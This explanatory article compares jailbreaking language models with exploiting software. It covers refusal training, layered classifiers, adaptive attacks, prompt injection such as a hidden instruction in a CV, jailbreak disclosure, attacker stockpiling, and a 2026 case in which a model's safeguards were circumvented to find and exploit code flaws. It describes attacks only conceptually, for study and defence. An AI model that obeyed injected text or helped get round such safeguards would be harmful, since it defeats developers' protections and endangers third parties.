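# Can jailbreaking language models be made as hard as exploiting software, and what would count as solving it?

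## What are refusal-based safeguards and jailbreaks?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. The companies that offer these models train them to decline some requests, such as those for help building a chemical weapon or writing ransomware. This training is one kind of safeguard, which is any measure a developer takes to stop a model from giving harmful help. Other safeguards include filters, access rules and monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to at least some jailbreaks, and that it suspects no company can currently offer perfect resistance.

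No one expects ordinary software to be perfect either. The makers of web browsers keep finding flaws in them, yet very few people could break into an up-to-date copy. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini set a similar standard for models in his forecasting question *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art, and anyone can download an open-weight system). "I don't need perfect", he wrote, and he named Linux, Chrome, Word and PDF viewers as programs that reliably withstand attack today. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes the same comparison in a footnote, but adds that software vulnerabilities are generally more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks.

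### How a model comes to refuse

Developers train a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text across an enormous body of writing. It picks up whatever helps with prediction, such as grammar, chemistry and programming, including knowledge of chemistry and programming that the developer would not want it to share. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the pretrained model as having broad capabilities and no built-in safety protocols. The model may produce harmful text or fail to follow instructions.

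The second phase, post-training, shapes how the model responds. Developers usually combine several methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, staff assemble examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals of requests for bomb-making instructions, and adjust the model until its output resembles the examples.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question. Their preferences become a reward signal, and further training shifts the model towards answers that score well.
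- In a variant of the same method, another AI system supplies the feedback by judging answers against written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment belong here.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests by changing the probabilities of its responses. A model that might well have answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a list of ingredients becomes far more likely to open with an apology. It still has the knowledge it gained in pretraining. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training modifies surface behaviour without changing the underlying capabilities.

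Some developers instead try to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the pretraining data. But much of the dangerous material is also useful. Text about pathogens, for example, helps a model assist with vaccine development. A model may also still piece together a dangerous capability from harmless-looking text that passed the filter. "Unlearning", which tries to delete specific knowledge after training, may be reversible with a small amount of further training. In mid-2025 the Forum reported that developers relied more on measures they could apply after deployment.

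A refusal is a learned tendency, which makes it different in kind from an access check. When someone tries to open a protected file, the operating system checks their identity against a list of permissions, and the wording of the request makes no difference. A model has no such list. In *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), written for the US policy group ARI, Ben Hayum explains the difference with a toy program that sorts animals into cats and dogs by the pointiness of their ears and the shape of their pupils. The program learns a boundary between the two groups from examples and uses it to classify each new animal. A language model makes a similar choice at each step, among roughly 100,000 possible pieces of text. The example is a simplification, since a model's refusals can't be plotted on two axes, but the model's boundary is also an approximation learned from examples, and an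 attacker can look for inputs that the examples covered badly.

An overcautious model can also block legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. The Forum gives medical questions as an example. Each new patch against jailbreaks tends to make a model over-refuse more.

Some recent training gives models options besides complying or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, which penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards any help the model can safely give. On a borderline question, the model may explain general principles but leave out actionable steps. In OpenAI's own comparison with its earlier model o3, the method improved safety on dual-use prompts and made the remaining failures less severe. *ALTSTEER* (2026) still describes refusal as the most common form of safety training, but notes that it has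 been criticised as shallow and brittle. The change matters less for the comparison with browsers than it might seem, because safe completion, like refusal, is a learned tendency.

### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a company decides that its model must never explain how to fold a paper aeroplane. The company runs the model on its own servers, and a customer asks the model for folding instructions.

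The first safeguard is access control, which determines who may use which version of a model and applies before the customer types anything. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. The paper-aeroplane company might likewise keep an unrestricted version for verified aeronautics teachers, but this customer has the ordinary version.

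Next the request goes to a safety classifier, a separate detector that reads prompts, outputs or the model's internal activations and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two classifiers, one for the customer's input and one for the model's output. If the input classifier flags the request, the main model never answers it. Products differ in what they show the customer next. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8.

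If the request gets through, it reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse such requests. The model may decline, or it may explain why paper wings produce lift but leave out the folding instructions.

If the model starts to give the folds anyway, the output classifier can cut the answer off, because it reads the text as the model writes it. Another kind of detector, a probe, examines the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Probes take little compute, and they can sometimes detect a problem when both the prompt and the answer look innocent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the two-classifier system that includes probes.

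The last safeguards work after the fact. The company logs exchanges and searches the logs for patterns that the live detectors missed. Human reviewers may look at what the software flags, and the company can then end the session, close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks in this way, and said that the policy created real difficulties with its customers.

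A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier look much alike to the customer, but one can fail while the other works. The output classifier can still catch an answer that the model should have refused to give, and the model's training can still lead it to refuse a disguised prompt that the input classifier missed. Monitoring doesn't stop a first attempt, but it can shorten the time a successful attacker goes unnoticed. Arranging several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses is called defence in depth. A jailbreak of the whole system therefore has to get past more safeguards than a jailbreak of the model alone. Readers can't tell from a claim that someone "jailbroke" a product how many of these layers were switched on.

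### Kinds of jailbreak and kinds of attack

Jailbreaks differ a great deal in how much they unlock. If the company forbids all paper folding, a narrow jailbreak might yield instructions for one aeroplane and fail on every other design. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests in a domain, so it would work for cranes, frogs and many other designs. How wide the range must be is a matter of convention, and studies set different thresholds, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. It also recognises "minor" jailbreaks, which are milder than narrow ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets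 past the classifier but unlocks only requests within that margin.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because causing serious harm usually takes several steps. Anthropic points out that a broader jailbreak is more likely to work for all of them, whereas someone with a narrow one may have to find a new jailbreak at each step.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker adapts to the target. In a static attack, the attacker chooses the prompts in advance, often from a public collection that worked against an older model, and gets no feedback from the target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the particular defence, tries an attack, and revises it based on the result. A defence that looks strong against static attacks can fail against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences. Most had originally been reported to stop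 almost all attacks. One of them, RPO, adds specially optimised text to the prompt to suppress harmful answers. An adaptive attack that learned from the system's responses succeeded against it 98% of the time.

Percentages like this one are attack success rates, a term with two common meanings. It can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works. If testers make ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 50 attempts succeed, each on a different request, the rate is 5% by attempts and 50% by requests. Someone who wants one particular answer and can try ten times will care about the second figure. Red-teaming, which is authorised work to defeat a safeguard in order to test it, can produce either.

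### Who the attacker is

Any claim about security needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker can see and do. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest, the attacker has all of the model's internal parameters. In the middle, the attacker can send any input and see the scores the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest, the attacker sends prompts and sees only the finished text. An ordinary customer of a hosted model has the lowest level of access, and an attacker in this position corresponds to someone who attacks a browser from a web page. Insiders, thieves who copy the model from the company's servers, and business customers with permission to retrain it pose different problems that need different remedies.

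It is less obvious how much effort to allow the outsider. Nasr and colleagues follow a convention from cryptography and assume an attacker who knows the design of the defence and has plenty of computing power. They say they want to know whether a defence works at all, which they treat as a separate question from how hard it is to break. The comparison with browsers is mostly about how hard it is to break. Hayum's account of security in general fits that comparison better, because it describes defenders who assume that weaknesses will always exist and try to make attacks difficult, expensive or risky enough that most people give up. On that view, the measurement should include the hours of skilled work, the number of queries and the number of closed accounts.

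The comparison with exploiting software does not cover models with downloadable weights. The weights are the parameters that training produced, and anyone with a copy can train the model further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs are sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. Whoever has the copy can also run it without any classifier, and no company logs their use or can close their account. Resistance to clever prompts is of little use here, because they don't need such prompts. The nearest parallel in software is probably copy protection on a program that runs on the user's own machine. If an open-weight model runs on someone else's server, however, an outsider who can reach it only through prompts is in the same position as with any other hosted model.

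### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking, in which a user works against the developer's intentions, with prompt injection, in which text from a third party hijacks a model against the user's intentions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who instructs a model to score each CV. One candidate has hidden a line of text in his CV that tells the model to approve him. He never uses the system himself, but the model may treat that line as an instruction when it reads his CV.

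In *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who named the attack, insists that the term applies only when an application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from elsewhere. He warns buyers that a detector trained on jailbreaks may miss an email that tells a digital assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Such a request contains nothing forbidden and does harm only because the wrong person made it. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap when a developer writes safety rules into the standing instructions that precede a conversation, because a user can then use prompt injection to jailbreak the product.

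In the same post, from March 2024, Willison judged prompt injection to be far more serious than jailbreaking. He thought the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he had not heard of a real crime that depended on one. That view was reasonable then but is now out of date. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after learning of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards.

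Both attacks exploit the same property of language models. As David C explains, a model receives a single stream of text and predicts the next piece of it, with no inherent line between an instruction and the material it applies to. A database, by contrast, can keep commands and data strictly apart, and programmers use this separation to prevent the older attack known as SQL injection. His remedy for prompt injection is to restrict by conventional means what the surrounding system can do, for example by denying privileged tools to a model that reads strangers' emails. This does little against someone who jailbreaks a model for its knowledge, because the answer itself is harmful.

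## How hard are ordinary software flaws to exploit, and does the comparison hold?

The price of a working exploit is one measure of how hard a browser or phone is to break into. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program or device. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Exploit brokers also buy flaws, but they keep them secret and sell them to clients such as governments.

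### What a working attack costs

In November 2025 Apple raised its top bug bounty to $2 million, for an attack that takes over an iPhone remotely without the owner tapping anything. Bonuses can bring the total above $5 million. Google pays up to $1.5 million for a comparable attack on its Pixel phones and up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

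Brokers offer more. In a 2024 price list printed by Security Affairs, the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone attack that requires no tap from the user. It offered $2 million to $3 million for a Chrome attack that also gained wider control of the computer, and $200,000 for one that stayed inside Chrome's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the machine. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for phone exploits (Paganini, 2023, *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits*).

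These are advertised offers, not recorded sales, and they are a rough guide to difficulty. Crowdfense's top offer tripled between 2019 and 2024, which Security Affairs attributes to better security in the products. Operation Zero attributed its own increase to high demand. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, concluded that most of the cost of a zero-day exploit comes from its value and scarcity, and little from labour. In the study's data, the median time from finding an exploitable flaw to finishing a working exploit was 22 days.

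At the other end of the range, some software is barely defended. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security built an AI system that found more than 300 critical zero-days in plugins for WordPress, the website software, in 72 hours. Each cost about $20 on average, according to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026). Solo volunteers with no security budget maintain many of these plugins, and Steven Yu of TrendAI warned that better-maintained code would cost more to search. "As hard as exploiting software" could therefore mean a cost of almost anything between $20 and $20 million. The programs Carlini named in his forecasting question, such as Chrome and Linux, are towards the expensive end.

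Even there, attackers do get in. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Fewer than 10% of the 2025 cases involved browsers. The Google team takes the low browser share as a sign that browser hardening works, but adds that attackers have also become better at hiding. The count includes only detected attacks. Nearly half of the cases involved business software and equipment. In security and networking devices, the flaws were often elementary, such as a failure to check input.

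Zero-days can also last a long time. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before the underlying flaw became public, though a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. They concluded that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

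That conclusion casts doubt on software as a model of a solved problem. Well-maintained software has only made attacks scarce enough that most people never face one. Apple says the only system-level attacks it sees on iPhones come from spyware that costs millions of dollars to develop and is used against very few people. A safeguard that keeps language models from helping with biological weapons might need to do better, because the few attackers who can afford to break it may be the ones it most needs to stop.

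### How software became harder to attack

Many serious exploits rely on memory corruption, which accounted for roughly 35% of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a customer's name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites the memory next to it. If that memory holds the location of the next instruction to run, an attacker can enter a name that replaces that location and so control what the program does next.

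Programmers can fix the missing check, but a browser has millions of lines of code and will have other mistakes like it. So the industry developed measures that work even when nobody knows where the mistakes are.

Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a single flaw. A modern browser handles web pages in a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker who takes over that process needs another flaw to reach the rest of the machine. This explains much of the gap between Crowdfense's two prices for Chrome. Firefox's security team announced further isolation in Attack & Defense's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), with a separate sandboxed process for graphics on every operating system. Attackers have adapted by going around the isolation. Charrier and colleagues found that the browser escapes discovered in 2025 all exploited parts of the operating system or hardware beneath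 the browser.

For a language model that uses tools, the direct counterpart to isolation is limiting access, as David C recommends against prompt injection. Such limits do little when the answer itself is the harm. An output classifier serves part of the same purpose by giving the attacker a second obstacle, though in some systems the trick that gets past the model also gets past the classifier.

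Safer programming languages go further by preventing the mistake itself. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory, and run-time checks stop a program from reading or writing past the end of a list. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement pursues a similar goal with protection built into the phone's hardware and operating system. Both work because a machine can check whether a program stays inside its own memory. Nobody has an equally exact test for harmful help, so refusal training has no real counterpart to a safer language. The closest thing is probably filtering dangerous material from pretraining data, since a jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned and can't work out.

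Automated testing does carry over from software to language models. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Developers can likewise have one model write attacks on another. But a crash is easy to recognise, whereas a person or another model has to judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

Hosted models are easier to update than software that customers install themselves. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change a safeguard for everyone at once. A software company can publish a fix in a day and then wait months for its customers to install it, and Ablon and Bogart note that attackers don't need zero-days against organisations that fall behind on updates.

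### AI is changing the yardstick

Most of the figures above come from a time when people had to find the flaws. In 2026 the cost of finding them fell quickly. Xint, a company that sells automated vulnerability discovery, tested seven generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the best model eight months earlier had run for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding the flaw, while one current model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint has a commercial interest in this result, and the test involved only one flaw. An attacker who found it would still need a way out of Chrome's sandbox.

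Forescout, another security firm, tested 50 models on a wider set of tasks. In 2026 half of them produced working exploits unaided, whereas 93% of models had failed a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. In May 2026 Google's analysts also linked a criminal group's zero-day exploit to AI-assisted development, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). The exploit bypassed the second step of a login, but the makers of the affected tool learned of the flaw before the group could carry out its planned mass attack.

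Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. According to AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions*, Google's figures show that attackers used an average of eleven zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, with 22 in August alone. AI-discovered flaws were also about twice as likely as others to let an attacker run code remotely. The monthly counts don't prove that AI caused the rise, since better detection would also increase them.

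Bounties have fallen for single bugs but remain high for complete attacks on hardened phones. Google cut its base reward for a Chrome memory flaw to $500 after a surge of AI-assisted reports, and researchers complained that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been. At the same time, Google raised its top rewards for attacks on Pixel phones. This gap may not last. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, written for a security research firm, d'Antoine (2026) calls the future of the exploit market one of the most hotly debated topics in her field.

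Stockpiled flaws may also stop being useful sooner than they did in RAND's data. AI Central describes two serious flaws that had survived for more than a decade in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites. One team found them in August 2026 with an OpenAI model, and a second team found them independently a few days later with a Google model. This is only one case, but teams that use similar models to search the same code plausibly tend to find the same flaws.

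Defenders can use these tools too, but they have to check and fix what the tools find. Yu's team needed 30 to 60 minutes to verify each WordPress flaw by hand, and the shared Internet Bug Bounty programme stopped taking new reports because it was receiving too many.

A standard that compares jailbreaks with software exploits therefore needs to specify a date. If attacks on browsers become ten times cheaper, a model could become "as hard to defeat as a browser" without any improvement in its safeguards. The difficulty of exploiting software also depends partly on the difficulty of jailbreaking, because a jailbroken model can be used to find software flaws.

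### Bugs and jailbreaks, stage by stage

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls jailbreaks the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation and predicts that companies will learn to manage them with the same kind of routine they use for software flaws. CVSS is the standard severity score for such flaws. The analogy works better at some stages than at others.

| Stage | Software flaw | Jailbreak |
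|---|---|---|
| Specification | Often an exact rule, such as a limit on which memory a program may use; design flaws are vaguer | A policy on harmful help, which people have to interpret |
| Discovery | Reading code, automated testing and, increasingly, AI search | Trying prompts, by hand or with another model |
| Reproducibility | Usually high on the same version of the program | Variable, since a model picks its words partly at random |
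| Skill needed | Very little for neglected plugins; a specialist team for a current phone | Very little for weakly defended models; much more where there are several layers |
| Transfer between products | Mostly confined to one product, or to products that share a component | Sometimes works on models from different companies |
| Disclosure | Established channels, time limits and public notices | Few channels, often with lasting secrecy |
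| Repair | Removes the flaw, but customers must install the fix | Reaches every user of a hosted model at once, but may miss variants |

The differences in specification also create problems in later rows of the table. Apple has built Target Flags into its systems. A researcher who captures one has shown, in a way that software can verify, exactly how much control the attack gained, and Apple bases the reward on that. No such flag exists for a harmful answer. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was partly about this problem. The method that led to the export controls got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write exploit code, and Anthropic described it as a borderline case of routine defensive work. Grading such a case is a task for severity scales.

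Software isn't always precise either. Charrier and colleagues point out that some flaws lie in the design, so the program does what its makers intended and they find it hard to see anything wrong. The login bypass that criminals built with AI exploited such a flaw, because a developer had written in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the tool's own login rules. Jailbreaks resemble these flaws much more than they resemble memory corruption.

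Jailbreaks seem to transfer between targets more easily than software exploits do. A Chrome exploit is usually useless against Safari, but an early automated attack called GCG optimised pieces of text that turned out to work on several models, according to a post in ICLR Blogposts, a series run by a machine-learning conference. The nearest case in software is a flaw in a component that many products share. Language models from different companies don't share code in that way, but their makers train them by similar methods on overlapping text.

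### Blocking a prompt and removing a weakness

In the earlier example, a company forbids its model to explain how to fold a paper aeroplane. A customer discovers that the model gives the folds when he asks for them as part of a story. The company could block his exact prompt, but he would get around the block by changing a few words. It could also train a classifier on hundreds of folding stories, which would stop most such attempts. Neither fix closes the other gaps in what the model learned to refuse, so a request in some other unfamiliar setting may work just as well.

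Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training an improved classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI, a US government testing body, confirmed the result. Anthropic had suspended the model on June 12 and announced its return on June 30. That would be a respectable turnaround for a software company, but the 99% figure covers only the reported technique.

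The ICLR post argues that patches generally leave the underlying vulnerability in place, so it is unsurprising when a small change to an attack beats the updated safeguard. It urges researchers to look for new kinds of weakness instead, and cites the early work on memory corruption as a model. It also concedes that deployed systems have become more robust in practice, mostly because companies have added other components around their models.

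Patching a browser doesn't make it safe either. Ablon and Bogart suggest that outsiders rarely rediscovered the flaws in the stockpile they studied either because flaws are very hard to find or because there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. If there are many, fixing one protects people only a little. Whether jailbreaks are hard to find or plentiful matters more than how quickly a company can patch them. A correct software patch, however, completely fixes its flaw, and safer programming languages can eliminate a whole class of flaws at once. Patching a model guarantees neither, because it only shifts the learned boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers.

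### Who can report a jailbreak?

Developers also need to hear about a problem before they can fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have nobody to report jailbreaks to. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers.

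By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades their findings against criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks, even ones it has already fixed, without its consent. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

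After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an agreement. Users can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the same for weapons-related jailbreaks. They think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risk.

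Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

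They ask developers to make four changes now:

- Limit secrecy to full prompts and harmful outputs, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and let them notify governments and other affected developers at any time.
- Publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them, ideally with an independent appeal.
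- Accept reports all year and across many kinds of harm, rather than for a month or two on one product.
- Share jailbreak data and fixes with each other regularly. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement for this among its members.

Later they want an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws between researchers and vendors since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the companies a limited time to fix it. It would pay researchers from a fund financed by the companies and publish statistics, including how long each fix took. A first step is FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026 to send reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

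The case for better channels seems strong, and the published terms of the bounty programmes support much of it. The analogy with software disclosure is weaker when it comes to publishing details. Once a software flaw is patched, publishing its details is fairly safe for anyone who has installed the patch. But if the fix for a jailbreak stops only the reported version, publishing the technique helps other people develop variants. Keeping full prompts secret reduces this risk, though how much a "general" description reveals will vary from case to case. A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working attacks that many people would like to steal.

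The proposed statistics would also help show how long a jailbreak keeps working. Attackers have reason to care about this, but there is very little public evidence on it.

### Would attackers save their best jailbreaks?

An attacker who finds a strong jailbreak can use it today or keep it for a more capable model. dlscience's *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a small model of this choice. Using a jailbreak exposes it to discovery, so the attacker picks one moment to use it. If the attacker waits, the developer may close the gap first, but later models can do more.

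Let Δ be the wait in months. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after the wait is 2^(−Δ/h). The capabilities of models double every τ months, and each doubling adds one unit of value to a successful attack, which makes an attack after the wait worth 1 + Δ/τ times an attack today. The expected value is the product:

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait, Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ, or no wait at all if that number is negative. For τ, dlscience takes 4.3 months, from a measurement by the research group METR of how quickly the length of task that models can complete is growing. With that figure, waiting pays only if the half-life is longer than about three months. Working the formula through for several half-lives gives:

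| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 6.9 years | 39% | 7.8 |

dlscience concludes that developers may be overestimating their safeguards, because they see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal. But this argument depends almost entirely on the half-life of a jailbreak, which the post leaves open. The five-year row uses the median that dlscience cites for software zero-days, and there is little reason to expect jailbreaks to last as long, since developers often change their models and classifiers and a saved jailbreak has to survive each change. With a six-month half-life, the gain from waiting is only about 20%, and the attacker accepts a 40% chance of ending up with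 nothing. Half-lives probably also differ a lot between companies. Anthropic had a fix ready within weeks of the Fable 5 report, whereas a company that doesn't read its reports may leave a gap open indefinitely.

The assumption about value is just as delicate, and dlscience says it could be wrong in either direction. If the value of an attack doubled along with capability, the formula would become 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h). An attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would then do best to wait forever, which shows that the formula can't be taken literally far into the future. If value instead levels off, because extra capability adds little once a model can write good ransomware, the attacker has less reason to wait.

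The model also leaves out impatience. Suppose an attacker values a gain one month away about 5% less than the same gain today, perhaps because he needs the money or might be arrested. With a half-life of twelve months, his best wait falls from 13 months to about five. The choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it is also less strict than the formula implies, since a careful attacker might use it a few times unnoticed and still have it next year.

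Evidence from software suggests that attackers differ in whether they use a flaw quickly or save it. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Help Net Security that criminals do best to use zero-days quickly, because extortion makes it hard to keep using one for long. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that Boko Haram trains its members to use them, so some people who misuse AI are clearly not waiting. Stockpiling jailbreaks makes more sense for an intelligence service with a large budget and no need for quick returns. dlscience thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are already doing this, but offers no direct evidence, and a successful stockpile would leave little evidence. A developer that sees few serious jailbreaks in use can therefore infer less about states than about criminals.

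## When has a safeguard been defeated, and how serious is it?

Developers can't count serious jailbreaks until they agree on what makes one serious. In June 2026 a dispute over that question took Claude Fable 5, a leading AI model, off the market for almost three weeks. Language models have nothing like Apple's Target Flags to prove that an attack worked. Judging a jailbreak means establishing whether the safeguard let through something the developer wanted to block, and whether this gave anyone a dangerous ability they didn't already have. Fable 5's safeguard did let through something it was meant to block, but according to Anthropic this gave no one a new dangerous ability.

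### The same request can serve attack or defence

Much of what a model knows about computer security is dual-use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. A bank's staff and a thief might type the same request to find flaws in the bank's code, the staff to fix them and the thief to break in. Anthropic writes that the difference between legitimate and harmful work is often who is doing it and under what authority, and a model can't reliably tell either from a prompt.

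Soon after Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
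| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, studying past attacks | Allow, and treat any block as a mistake |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, such as ways of evading detection software. It says it blocks them anyway because they could do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

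Searching for flaws is the hardest case. It appears in both of the middle categories, and which one applies depends only on what other models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that its competitors' models would also find, but not those that only top experts could identify. A classifier that checks the request can't apply this rule directly, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The output shows the flaw, but a classifier that checks it still has to estimate whether another model would have found the same one.

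Under this rule, a request can also move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one as other models improve, even though its wording and the answer stay the same. By contrast, a web page that corrupts the browser's memory has broken the browser's security rules whether or not other browsers have the same flaw.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On June 12 the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again.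 It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

On June 12, Anthropic said the Amazon researchers' technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said a demonstration had found a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

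Security work is a clear example of the dual-use problem. Anthropic lists fixing flaws as benign work, but nobody can fix a flaw without first finding it. Security staff also write exploit code to prove that a flaw is real, and the same code gives an attacker a starting point.

Anthropic mainly argued that the technique had gained the researchers nothing. It reported that less capable models in its tests, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

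These claims come from Anthropic, which wanted to put its product back on sale, and press coverage does little to check them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, for example, repeats the results and cites Anthropic as its source. Researchers at CAISI, the government testing body, had access to both the old and the new safeguards and could have disputed the claims. Anthropic says they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is about the safeguards in general, so it could be right even if the Amazon technique was dangerous.

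The government's reasons are harder to assess. The directive cited national security authorities, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Officials may have thought the demonstrated behaviour was dangerous in itself, or they may have worried about what more skilled people could do with the same technique.

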